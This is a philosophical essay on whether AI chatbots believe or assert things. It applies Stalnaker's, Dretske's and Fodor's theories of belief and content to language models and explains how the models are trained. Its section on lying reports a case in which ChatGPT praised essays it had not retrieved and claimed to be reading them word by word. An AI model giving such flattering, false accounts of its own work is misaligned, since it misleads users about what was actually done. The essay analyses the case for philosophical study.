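# Attributing beliefs and assertions to AI systems from their causes and uses

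## The question and the terms it needs

People often say that a chatbot believes something or claims something, and philosophers disagree about whether such talk is literally true. A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Current ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on language models, which are neural networks that engineers have trained to predict the next piece of a text. Suppose a user asks Claude for the capital of Spain and it answers, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss this exchange, which they take from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. It makes a good example because nobody disputes the geography. Four questions remain open all the same:

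1. Does the sentence have its ordinary English meaning, so that it is true if Madrid is the capital of Spain and false otherwise?
2. Does the system refer to the city of Madrid when it produces the word "Madrid"?
3. Does the system believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain?
4. Does the system assert that Madrid is the capital of Spain, as a geography teacher might?

Stone and Stojnić address the question about the sentence and leave aside whether Claude itself means anything by it. Even the question about the sentence is controversial. In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningful*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye start from the premise that an utterance has meaning only with the help of a speaker's intentions, and conclude that the outputs of LLMs are meaningless. At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT makes assertions and has beliefs and desires, on a par with a human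 speaker. Many positions lie in between, because someone can accept that the sentence is meaningful and true and still deny that the system believes it.

### A parrot, a recording and a liar

The answers can differ even in familiar cases without AI. Suppose a parrot has learned from its owner to squawk "Madrid is the capital of Spain." The owner understands the sentence, but the parrot has no opinion about Spain and has not told anyone anything. Assaturian's *Why Children, Parrots, and Actors Cannot Speak* explains that the Stoics made this distinction, counting both a parrot's "Welcome home!" and an actor's lines on stage as superficial speech. Wanderer's *Parrots* discusses a harder case from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which a parrot reliably squawks "that's red" when something red is in front of it, and a human reporter makes the same noise in the same circumstances. If only the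 human is reporting a colour, the difference must lie in something other than how reliably the noise tracks red things.

It is less clear whether the first parrot refers to Madrid. Stone and Stojnić deny that a gust of wind that happens to sound like "Spain" has produced a word. But the parrot copied its sound from someone who was using the word, and some philosophers think this kind of history is most of what reference requires. A chatbot also does more than a parrot. The University of Reading's *Can language models like ChatGPT use words meaningfully* points out that language models learn grammatical categories and relations that their training text never labels.

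The answers are different for a recording. Suppose a museum plays a tape on which a guide says that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The sentence has its ordinary meaning, "Madrid" refers to the city, and visitors can learn something from it, but the loudspeaker believes nothing. The guide made the assertion. As Nickel (2013) observes in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, when a device only carries a message, a human remains its sole author. The question of who made the assertion is harder when no human composed the message, and nobody at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote Claude's sentence about Madrid. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, quotes a question from Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller about airport announcements. If an announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, why is the same announcement not an assertion when a computer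 makes it, given that passengers learn from both in the same way?

A man who wrongly thinks that Barcelona is the capital of Spain might tell a rival that it is Madrid, to make the rival lose a quiz. He uses meaningful words, refers to Madrid and makes an assertion, but he does not believe what he asserts. So asserting something does not require believing it, though it may still require the ability to have beliefs. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find that weaker requirement plausible. They quote Bernard Williams, who thought that asserting involves deciding to say something that may or may not mirror one's belief. The man in the quiz example has beliefs, so his case does not show that something without any beliefs can make assertions. A person can also believe a sentence and say it without asserting it. A sound engineer who knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain might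 say "Madrid is the capital of Spain" just to test a microphone. Williams and Bayne give this example with the capital of Chad.

### Belief, content and assertion

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true. It need not involve doubt or reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of believing that one has a head, which few people ever consider. What a person believes is a proposition, which is roughly what a declarative sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, one person may hope that Madrid will remain the capital while another doubts it.

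The content of a state or sentence is what it represents as being the case, and so what would make it true or false. A theory of content explains which facts give a state or sentence its content. For example, it should explain why a pattern of activity in a brain or computer is about Madrid rather than about Lisbon or nothing. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe two conditions on which naturalistic theories have converged. For a state to be about something, it must carry information about that thing because the thing reliably causes it, and the system must use that information to guide what it does next.

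Any such theory must also allow for misrepresentation, where a state has false content. Millière and Buckner illustrate the difficulty with a frog. Flies trigger a certain state in the frog's brain, and occasionally a bee does too. If the content were whatever causes the state, it would be "fly or bee", and the frog could never be wrong. Many theorists therefore appeal to function, meaning what the state is supposed to respond to, given its history of selection or learning.

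Assertion is the speech act of presenting something as true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, Gottlob Frege distinguished the content of an utterance from its force. Uttering a sentence with the right content is not enough to assert it, since someone who says "If Madrid is the capital of Spain, the ministries are there" does not assert that Madrid is the capital. The same proposition can also appear in a question, a guess or a wish. Philosophers disagree about what gives an utterance the force of an assertion. Candidates include the speaker's beliefs and intentions, a commitment the speaker takes on, and norms that govern the practice.

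### Two ways to think about belief

A hope and a belief can have the same content, so an account of belief must explain more than content. On representational theories, a believer has an inner representation with that content, and its role is to be available for drawing conclusions and deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for days, and then mentions it to a daughter during a video about molluscs. On this view, something Kai stored caused the remark.

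Dispositional theories start from the believer's pattern of actual and possible behaviour. To believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain is to be ready to agree when asked, to be surprised on learning otherwise, and to rely on it when making plans. The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. He behaves just as his neighbours do, so it seems natural to say that he believes tax returns are due in April, even if nobody knows what is inside his head. Dispositionalists conclude that inner structure matters only because it supports the pattern of behaviour.

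The standard objection is that no particular behaviour follows from a belief alone. People who expect rain carry umbrellas only if they want to stay dry, and a Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges were wrong in 1937 had good reason to keep quiet. Many dispositionalists have responded by including other mental states in their descriptions of the dispositions, and by counting private reactions such as silent disapproval. Interpretationists rely on observable behaviour, and attribute whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of it as a whole. Functionalists define belief by its typical causes and effects, a definition that both dispositionalists and interpretationists can accept.

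In the Madrid example, the choice changes what counts as evidence. A representationalist will ask whether anything inside the model has the content that Madrid is the capital, and how the model uses it. A dispositionalist will vary the question, or ask the system to plan a visit to the Spanish parliament, and check whether the answers are consistent.

### How a language model comes to answer "Madrid"

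A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Before the network can process the user's question, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. From these, the units compute further temporary numbers, called activations, layer by layer. The attention mechanism makes the activations for one token depend on other tokens, so "capital" in a question about Spain has different activations from "capital" in a report on investment.

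At the end the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete.

The context is the text that the network processes. It contains the user's question, the conversation so far and usually some company instructions that users do not see. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular context, whereas the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. An instance is one run of the model on one context.

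The weights come from training, which starts with pretraining. Engineers feed the network text from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words. At each point an algorithm compares the network's prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token. The error is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01. Millière and Buckner describe the pretrained network as a capable completion engine that cannot reliably hold a conversation. If someone asks it for the capital of Spain, it may answer or carry on with more quiz questions.

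Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Engineers train the model further on examples of good responses, then use people's rankings of its outputs to reward the kind of answer people prefer. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Because of these later stages, Millière and Buckner regard it as a fallacy to infer from pretraining that a language model only predicts tokens. They add that a system's training objective does not fully describe what the system does. Finding out what it does takes experiments on the trained model.

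Users interact with a deployed system, which is the model after post-training together with its instructions, memory and any tools. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds prompts, tracks the state of a task and calls tools such as a web browser. The harness can run the model in a loop, so that the model produces an action, receives the result as new text and continues. With retrieval, software searches for relevant documents and puts them into the context. The word "Madrid" may then depend more on a web page the system just fetched than on anything in pretraining. An agent can also act on the answer, for example by booking a flight.

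### Lying and honesty

Much of the practical interest in these questions concerns lying and honesty, which philosophers define in terms of belief and assertion. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, reports growing agreement that the intention to deceive is not necessary, and many philosophers now require a genuine assertion instead. Both definitions require a belief. Whether the statement is true or false does not determine whether the speaker lied, since an honest person can be mistaken and the man in the quiz lied by saying something true.

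Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 case in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked for help choosing some for a literary agent. ChatGPT praised the essays without having retrieved them. When Guinzburg asked whether it was really reading them, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word." If those words had their ordinary meaning, the answer was false. It was a lie only if the system asserted it and believed it to be false. A system without beliefs could neither lie nor make an honest mistake. Calling the answer "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense also presupposes an assertion, one whose truth the speaker has not bothered to assess. Some researchers define lying more broadly, as any behaviour whose function is to give others false information. That definition requires no beliefs, but it includes kinds of deception that would not ordinarily count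 as lying.

Developers face the same difficulty when they try to make models honest. Stone and Stojnić quote 2022 work by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who wanted language models to be honest, which they explained as not fabricating information or misleading the user. A developer can check many answers against the facts, and training on such checks may well make a system more accurate. But sincerity, in Marsili's words, "is measured against the mind, not against the world". To train or test for sincerity, a developer would first have to establish that the system has beliefs and then find out what they are.

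## Belief as a state that tracks facts and guides action

Testing whether a chatbot is sincere first requires an account of what it takes for a physical system to have a belief. In *Inquiry*, Robert Stalnaker (1984) proposes that a belief is a state of a creature that is caused by facts about the world and guides what the creature does. He calls this account causal-pragmatic. It does not assume that believers think in sentences, so it can apply to animals and perhaps to machines.

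The account is meant to explain belief without already relying on beliefs or meanings. According to the philosopher Barry Loewer, whom Stanley quotes in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, an account that explains belief by the information a state carries under certain conditions must describe the state, the information and the conditions without using any notion of meaning or belief.

### The two halves of the account

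Suppose a driver glances at her fuel gauge, sees the needle near empty and leaves the motorway to buy petrol. She believes that the tank is almost empty. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, puts Stalnaker's two requirements together in a definition, which runs roughly as follows. An agent A believes that P if and only if:

(a) A is in a state that, under optimal conditions, A would be in only if P, and because P or because of something that entails P; and

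(b) A is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy A's desires in a world where P and A's other beliefs were true.

Clause (a) is the causal half, and it gives the state its content. When the gauge and the driver's eyes are working, she gets into this state only if the tank is almost empty, and because it is. Stalnaker calls this relation indication. Tang's *Intentionality and Partial Belief* explains it with Stalnaker's example of tree rings. Under optimal conditions, a tree has ten rings only if it is ten years old, and because it is.

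Clause (b), the pragmatic half, makes the state a belief instead of some other state with the same content. Stopping for petrol is a good way for the driver to get home if the tank is almost empty, but it wastes ten minutes if the tank is full. Stalnaker defines desire in a matching way. Someone who desires that P is inclined towards actions that would be likely to make P true, provided that the person's beliefs are correct.

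### Why action alone does not settle what someone believes

The pragmatic half goes back to Frank Ramsey's contribution to *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore. Ramsey imagines a chicken that stops eating a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. In one sense of "believe", the chicken believes that these caterpillars are poisonous, because avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey suggests more generally that any actions that are useful exactly when P is true might count as a belief that P. He offers this only for simple beliefs like the chicken's, and then turns to beliefs that people express in words or other symbols, so applying the idea to a chatbot's verbal answers goes further than he did.

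J. T. Whyte later went further, proposing that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it leads to will fulfil the believer's desires. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, discusses two objections. One is that an action's success also depends on the believer's other beliefs. If I go to get cookies that I believe are in the cupboard, for example, my success also depends on my belief about where the cupboard is. The usual response is that the same belief combines with different beliefs to produce many actions, so its content can be worked out like an unknown in a set of simultaneous equations.

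The other objection is that the cupboard may be locked, in which case I fail even though all my beliefs are true. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing stands in their way. Nanay finds this unconvincing, since I can set off for the kitchen with no belief about obstacles, as long as I don't believe there is one. If Whyte instead defines the extra belief as whatever would guarantee success, his theory becomes true by definition. Nanay keeps Ramsey's idea only for the states that immediately guide bodily action. The locked cupboard is less of a problem for Stalnaker's version, because it requires only that the actions would tend to satisfy the agent's desires.

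A more serious problem is that actions depend on beliefs and desires together. Speaks quotes an example from Stalnaker in which Mary plays her cello badly at three in the morning. The natural explanation is that she is angry with her neighbour Fred, wants him to suffer and believes the noise will make him suffer. But she would do the same if she wanted Albert to suffer and believed the noise would make Albert suffer. Watching Mary for longer would not settle which explanation is right, because an observer could replace Fred with Albert in all the beliefs and desires attributed to her and still predict everything she does.

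Ramsey did find a way to separate how strongly people believe things from how strongly they want things. As *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* explains, the method uses preferences among gambles. It starts with a proposition that the agent has no stake in and considers as likely as not, such as a coin's landing heads. Gambles on the coin show how much the agent values various outcomes. Now suppose the agent prefers A to B, and is indifferent between getting C for certain and a gamble that yields A if P is true and B if it is false. The strength of the agent's belief in P is then

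bel(P) = (des(C) − des(B)) / (des(A) − des(B))

where des measures how much the agent values an outcome. If A is worth 10, B is worth 0 and C is worth 7, the belief has a strength of 0.7. However, the method requires someone to describe the gambles first. It can measure how confident Mary is that Fred will suffer, but only if we already know that her attitudes are about Fred.

Stalnaker uses the causal half of the account to determine who Mary's state is about. It is about Fred because, under optimal conditions, facts about Fred would produce it and facts about Albert would not.

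### Why indication alone makes fuel gauges believers

Many things indicate facts without being beliefs. A fuel gauge indicates how much petrol is in the tank, and the temperature of a pavement indicates the temperature of the air above it. Stalnaker's own example is a bald head shiny enough to reflect its surroundings. The pragmatic half rules out the gauge and the pavement, since neither acts to satisfy desires.

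Speaks argues that requiring a state to both track facts and guide action still counts too many states as beliefs. For example, a bald baseball player might run towards the fence to catch a ball that is actually about to hit him on the head. A state of his brain indicates that the ball will land near the fence, and the reflection on his head indicates that it is about to hit him. His running makes sense if he believes that the ball will land near the fence and wants to catch it, but it makes equal sense if he believes that the ball will hit him on the head and wants it to do so while he runs. Stalnaker could reply that the indicating state must cause the action, which would exclude the reflection.

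But Speaks describes another case, in which a person's skin temperature accurately indicates that the air is at 97.6°F and helps cause the person to look for air conditioning. The person believes that it is hot, but has no belief about the exact temperature.

A natural explanation is that the skin's temperature has too little to do with the rest of the person's thinking. The person cannot use the figure of 97.6 to answer a question or to work out whether yesterday was hotter. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich distinguishes beliefs from other states that help to produce them. Beliefs, unlike those states, are accessible to consciousness and inferentially integrated, meaning that they combine freely with other beliefs in reasoning. A researcher can test for integration without first settling whether a system is conscious. *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* adds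 that our judgements about how to describe a belief depend partly on what else the person believes. For example, we would hesitate to say that a child believes Madrid is the capital of Spain if the child can repeat the sentence but has no idea what a country is.

### False beliefs and optimal conditions

On Stalnaker's account, the content of a belief depends on what would cause the state under optimal conditions. This allows for false beliefs, which would be impossible if a belief that P had to be caused by P. Suppose the driver's tank is full, but her gauge is stuck near empty. She still believes that the tank is almost empty, because with a working gauge she would be in that state only if it were.

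Stalnaker does not define optimal conditions exactly. As Tang reports, he appeals to a presumption that people's beliefs match their surroundings and result from them, so that a false belief needs an explanation. The explanation may be in the environment, as with optical illusions and other misleading evidence, or in the believer, as with wishful thinking or misremembering.

Critics object that this account assumes what it should explain. Speaks points out that Stalnaker cannot define optimal conditions as those in which a person's beliefs are true, because he needs the conditions to say what the beliefs are. Ruling out illusions raises the same problem if an illusion is an experience that represents the world incorrectly, and so does ruling out misremembering, which seems to be having a memory whose content is false.

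The objection has little force for simple instruments. An engineer can say that a gauge is working when its float moves freely and its wiring is intact, without mentioning what the needle means. Something similar may be possible for eyesight, but it is much harder for the belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain, which most people get from teachers and books. Optimal conditions would have to include the reliability of those sources, and a reliable source is one whose statements are usually true. This matters for language models because almost everything they could believe about Spain would come from what people have written. Some philosophers try to avoid the problem by appealing to a state's function instead of optimal conditions.

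Speaks also argues that any definition of optimal conditions will give beliefs too much content. Under optimal conditions, the driver is in her state partly because the tank is almost empty and partly because the conditions are optimal, since otherwise she might have misread the gauge. So her state indicates both that the tank is almost empty and that conditions are optimal. Anyone who believes anything would then also believe that conditions are optimal, but many people think some of their own beliefs are mistaken. Stalnaker could treat the optimal conditions as background and exclude them from the content. But one of those conditions is that the driver's eyes are working, and people can believe that their eyes are working.

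Stalnaker's account also has difficulty with degrees of confidence. Tang notes that it would be absurd to say that, under optimal conditions, someone has a confidence of 0.01 in P only if P is true. Restricting the account to high confidence does not help, because confidences of 0.7 and 0.8 would both indicate P, and the account could not distinguish them. The pragmatic side has a similar problem. In an example from *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014), Ida has a confidence of 0.5 in P and accepts a free bet that pays $500 if P is false. Her action succeeds when P is false, so its success does not show that P is the content of her state. As it stands, the account is best suited to outright belief.

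### One belief for all of mathematics

Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with a set of possible worlds, or ways things could have been. For Stalnaker, to represent something is to distinguish between possibilities. The belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain separates the worlds where Madrid is the capital from the worlds where, say, Seville is.

A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so all mathematical truths have the same content. As Stanley points out, this means that there is only one mathematical truth, and anyone who knows that 0 = 0 already knows it. The problem also arises outside mathematics. If P entails Q, then "P" and "P and Q" are true in the same worlds, so anyone who believes P also believes Q, even if the connection is hard to see.

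Stalnaker accepts this because he thinks it follows from the causal-pragmatic account. Suppose P and Q are true in exactly the same worlds. Then a state that occurs only if P also occurs only if Q, and actions that would satisfy someone's desires if P were true would also do so if Q were true. Stalnaker admits that the examples seem to show that the view is wrong, but there is also an argument for it, so he looks for another explanation of the examples. He still defended the view in a later article (Stalnaker 1990).

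Stalnaker's explanation has two parts. Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. When we say that a student who has never heard of the theorem does not believe it, Stalnaker thinks we may mean that the student does not believe that a certain sentence is true. Believing that the sentence is true is not trivial, because its truth depends on what it means, and it could have meant something else. He adds that people keep some of their beliefs in separate compartments. Someone who believes two things may not put them together, and so may not believe what follows from both.

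Hartry Field objected that the student may also understand the sentence, and so believe that it means that the equation has no such solution. On Stalnaker's view, the student also believes that the equation has no such solution, because everyone believes every necessary truth. Together, these beliefs entail that the sentence is true. Stalnaker can reply that the student keeps the two beliefs in separate compartments. But Speaks points out that the belief about what the sentence means is enough by itself. Since the theorem is a necessary truth, the fact that the sentence means what it does already entails that it is true.

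Stalnaker could say that the student does not know which proposition the sentence expresses. But this is hard to accept when the student understands every word and could start looking for a counterexample. The account therefore works best for facts that could have been otherwise, such as which city is the capital of Spain.

### A thermostat, a bacterium and a driver

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy argued that ascribing beliefs to machines is sometimes correct, if done conservatively. He suggested that a thermostat can have just three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. Taken literally, Stalnaker's definition may also allow the thermostat to have beliefs. Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes. Under normal conditions, the strip reaches a certain position only if the room is cold,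 and because it is. If we count the temperature setting as a desire, then turning on the heating would satisfy that desire if the room were cold. The thermostat even seems capable of error, since a candle under it can keep the heating off in a freezing room.

But the position of the strip indicates the strip's own temperature at least as well as the room's. If the content is that the strip is warm, the candle has caused no error. The thermostat does only one thing, so nothing else in its behaviour favours either description. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, much of the classic literature assumed that thermostats and chess computers count as believers only on strongly dispositional views. It adds that language models challenge this assumption, because they could count as believers on a wider range of theories if their representational capacities are complex enough.

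Some marine bacteria, which the philosopher Fred Dretske used as an example (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), are a harder case. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north points partly downwards, so swimming towards it takes the bacteria away from surface water, whose oxygen is toxic to them. Feser (2010) explains that a nearby bar magnet can disorient a bacterium, which then seems to misrepresent where the oxygen-free water is.

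Unlike the thermostat, the bacterium has needs of its own, and it may die if it goes the wrong way. But it is unclear what its state represents. If the state represents only the direction of the surrounding magnetic field, the bar magnet has not misled the bacterium. Dretske acknowledged this problem, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes how the same kind of indeterminacy has led people to doubt the whole project of explaining representation in natural terms. Dretske also denied that these bacteria have full beliefs, because he thought belief requires an integrated set of such indicating systems, which the organism acquires partly by learning from association. He considered the question of how rich the set must be mostly terminological. Ramsey's chicken comes closer to belief than the bacterium does, because it learned to avoid the caterpillars.

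The driver's belief has many more effects. It leads her to stop for petrol, to warn her brother when he asks to borrow the car and to avoid a remote mountain road. If she wanted an excuse to miss a dinner, the same belief might lead her to drive on. These varied effects help to settle what the belief is about. When a mechanic tells her that the gauge is stuck, she stops worrying about petrol and concludes that last week's detour to a petrol station was unnecessary. If her belief were only about the position of the needle, she would have no reason to change her mind, since the needle has not moved.

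### What a language model would have to satisfy

Stalnaker's account supplies the first four of the conditions below. The fifth comes from Stich and Dretske, and cases like the skin temperature show why it is needed. Not everyone would insist on all five. For example, interpretationists, who go by observable behaviour, may see no need for a separate condition about causes. On the account developed here, a language model believes that P, for instance that Madrid is the capital of Spain, only if it meets these conditions:

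1. A causal route from the facts. The model has an internal state that, under suitable conditions, it would be in only if P, and because P or because of something that entails P. We must be able to describe those conditions without mentioning beliefs or meanings. If Spain's capital were Seville, people would have written different things, and a model trained on their writing should be in a different state.

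2. Room for error. The state can occur when P is false and still have the content that P. A false sentence in the output is not enough, because the internal state itself has to be mistaken. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that most interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of AI models, does not seem to deal with this problem.

3. Influence on action across tasks. The same state affects what the system does in many different tasks, such as answering a quiz question, addressing a letter to the Spanish government and booking a trip to see the parliament. A state that affects only the answer to one question is too much like the strip in the thermostat.

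4. Desires or goals for the state to serve. The system has a disposition to bring about certain outcomes, and there is some way to identify them besides choosing whatever goals fit the belief we want to attribute. If a system had no desires at all, it would make no sense to ask which actions would satisfy them if P were true.

5. Integration with other states. The state combines with others in reasoning and changes in response to evidence. A system that believes Madrid is the capital should be able to infer that an embassy in the Spanish capital is in Madrid. If it then learns that the capital has moved, it should stop relying on that inference.

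## Whether text carries information about the world into the model

Stalnaker's account requires an internal state that depends on a fact. In a model that learned from text, this dependence has to pass through several steps. For example, officials, journalists and residents observe that Madrid is the capital of Spain and write about it. Developers collect this writing into training data, and training on the data sets the model's weights. When a user asks for Spain's capital, the weights and the question together produce an activation, which leads to the answer "Madrid."

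### Where the chain could break

The first problem is that observers can be wrong, and many facts have no observers, such as the number of sparrows in a Madrid park this morning. People also lie, joke, write novels and leave out what everyone knows. A true sentence can go out of date. A letter from 1603 might correctly place the Spanish court in Valladolid, but the court stayed there for only a few years. Developers then choose which texts to keep, and their collection ends on some date, so it doesn't reflect later changes.

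Training rewards a model for predicting the next token whether or not the sentence is true, so it reinforces common mistakes as well as common truths. Models may also store a fact so that they can recall it in only one direction. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the "reversal curse", in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. The same models answer correctly when both facts are in the context, so the problem lies in how training stores them.

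The last links depend on the context and on the wording of the answer. If a user asks about a novel in which Seville is the capital, the activation should be different. Models also do better when the right answer is common text. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Later reasoning models do much better, but the effect remains.

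Few of these problems threaten the answer about Madrid, because so many people have written about it independently. They matter more for a village whose population appears on a single web page.

### Dretske's definition of information

Dretske, who discussed the magnetic bacteria, tried to say exactly when one thing carries information about another. According to Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

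P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, the probability that there is petrol is 1. The dependence must also be lawful and not a coincidence. A thermometer in one room carries no information about another room that happens to be equally warm.

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with a probability of 0.91, without carrying the information that s is both. Second, a lower threshold would violate what he calls the xerox principle, that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Information could be lost along a chain even though every link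 met the threshold. Third, someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know, before looking, that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

The xerox principle is especially relevant to language models, because their training text contains copies of copies. If each link in a chain of six preserved the truth 95% of the time, and errors were independent and never cancelled out, the whole chain would preserve it only about 74% of the time. Training data is more reliable than a single chain because thousands of writers may report the same fact, but many of them copied from each other, so they are less reliable than thousands of independent witnesses.

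On Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that a city is its country's capital only if, given the state, the probability that the city is the capital is 1. Errors in training text can prevent a model's state from meeting this requirement. Suppose a model enters a certain state whenever its training text contains many sentences calling a city the capital of its country. People often write this about Sydney and Istanbul, which are not capitals, so the probability is below 1. The state therefore does not carry the information that a city is the capital, even for Madrid, where the text is right.

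Dretske has a reply to such worries. Engineers assessing a voltmeter ignore the possibility that its spring will suddenly behave like putty, and treat the spring as one of the "channel conditions", the stable background against which they measure everything else. A defender of Dretske could similarly ignore the possibility that the whole world has misreported Spain's capital. But this reply does not cover ordinary errors. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, gives the example of a doorbell. Perhaps we can take the wiring for granted, but children sometimes ring doorbells and run away, so a ring does not make it certain that there is a visitor. Mistakes on the web are at least as common as this prank, so a statement there does not make what it says certain either.

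Dretske does not require every belief to carry information, since that would rule out false beliefs. He thinks a belief's content is the kind of information that an internal structure came to carry during learning, and the structure can later occur when that content is false. But the mistakes about Sydney and Istanbul were already there while the model was learning, so it is unclear why the content should be "this city is the capital" rather than "this city is the capital or people often write that it is."

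### Information without certainty

Philosophers who like Dretske's approach have often dropped its requirement of certainty. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the requirement was a mistake but that Dretske's general plan could survive without it. Scarantino proposes that a signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state of affairs, given some background data. He distinguishes this change from the signal's overall support, which is how probable the state of affairs is once the signal has occurred. Dretske's definition requires both an increase in probability and the highest possible overall support.

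Here is an invented example. A researcher has a list of statements of the form "X is the capital of Y", half of them true. A certain state in a model is active for 95% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones. When the state is active, the probability that the statement is true is

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.525 ≈ 0.905

The state raises the probability that a statement is true from 0.5 to about 0.905, so it carries information in Scarantino's sense but not in Dretske's. If only 1% of the statements on the list were true, the same state would raise the probability from 0.01 to about 0.088. It would still carry information in Scarantino's sense, but a statement that activated it would probably be false.

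Under the weaker definition, language models can easily carry information about the world, but a single state can also easily carry information about too many things. For example, a state that raises the probability that Madrid is the capital of Spain also raises the probability that Madrid has embassies, and that many people have written "Madrid is the capital of Spain." We therefore can't determine which of these the state represents just from the information it carries in this sense.

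### Does the state track Madrid or "Madrid"?

Jerry Fodor proposed a way to pick out the right cause. Dogs cause a certain state in someone's brain, and so do foxes in bad light. Fodor thought that the state means "dog" because foxes cause it only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing the state, foxes would stop too, but the reverse is not true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* states the theory in three conditions. A state "X" means X if:

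1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything else causes "X"s, its doing so depends on Xs causing "X"s, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dog, whose salivation does not mean food, even though its salivation at a bell depended historically on its salivation at food.

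For language models, the hardest objection is that Fodor's conditions seem to pick out the word "Madrid" instead of the city. The city causes the relevant state of the model, M, only by way of the word, so if the word stopped causing M, the city would too. But if Spaniards renamed the city, the word could still cause M even though the city no longer caused the word. The city's connection to M therefore depends on the word's, and not the other way round, so by Fodor's test M means the word. The encyclopedia's entry presents the original version of this argument, in which a brain state turns out to mean the image of a dog on the retina.

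One reply is that M does not depend on any single word. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) defends the view that language models represent the world, and its published version cites Anthropic's research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. That research found that the same internal features respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese, and that language-specific circuits handle only the final step of translation. If M responds to "Madrid", to its Chinese name and to "the city where the Prado is", then M does not mean any one of these expressions. But a critic can still say that M tracks talk about Madrid in general. Fodor's theory doesn't answer this critic, because with so many routes to M there may be no single connection on which all the others depend.

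Another reply is that humans have the same problem. We see a dog only when light reaches the retina, yet we think about dogs and not about retinal images. So the objection is not specific to machines, but this leaves open whether M is about the city. Many philosophers would say that the brain state is about dogs because its function is to respond to dogs, which matter to the animal as retinal images do not. This reply is risky for language models because pretraining rewards them for predicting text, so the function of their states may be to respond to text.

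The driver who changed her mind when she learned that her fuel gauge was stuck suggests a test. Suppose we tell a system that some of its sources about a town were forged. If its state were only about what people have written, this should make no difference, because people did write the forged sources. If the system stops relying on what those sources claimed, and on whatever it inferred from them, its state is behaving as if it were about the town. A critic may object that the system also learned from text how people react to corrections, but people learn much of this from others too. The test is whether the revision extends to new inferences.

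### The octopus and the limits of form

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no system could learn meaning from the form of language alone. In their thought experiment, as van Duijn and colleagues retell it, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and then impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk but fails when the other islander asks for help against a bear, because it has never had access to the things the words refer to.

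The octopus does receive information in Scarantino's sense. If the islanders mention coconuts more often after storms, a pattern in the messages raises the probability that there has been a storm. This is consistent with Bender and Koller's conclusion, which is about meaning. A tree also carries information about its age in its rings without understanding anything.

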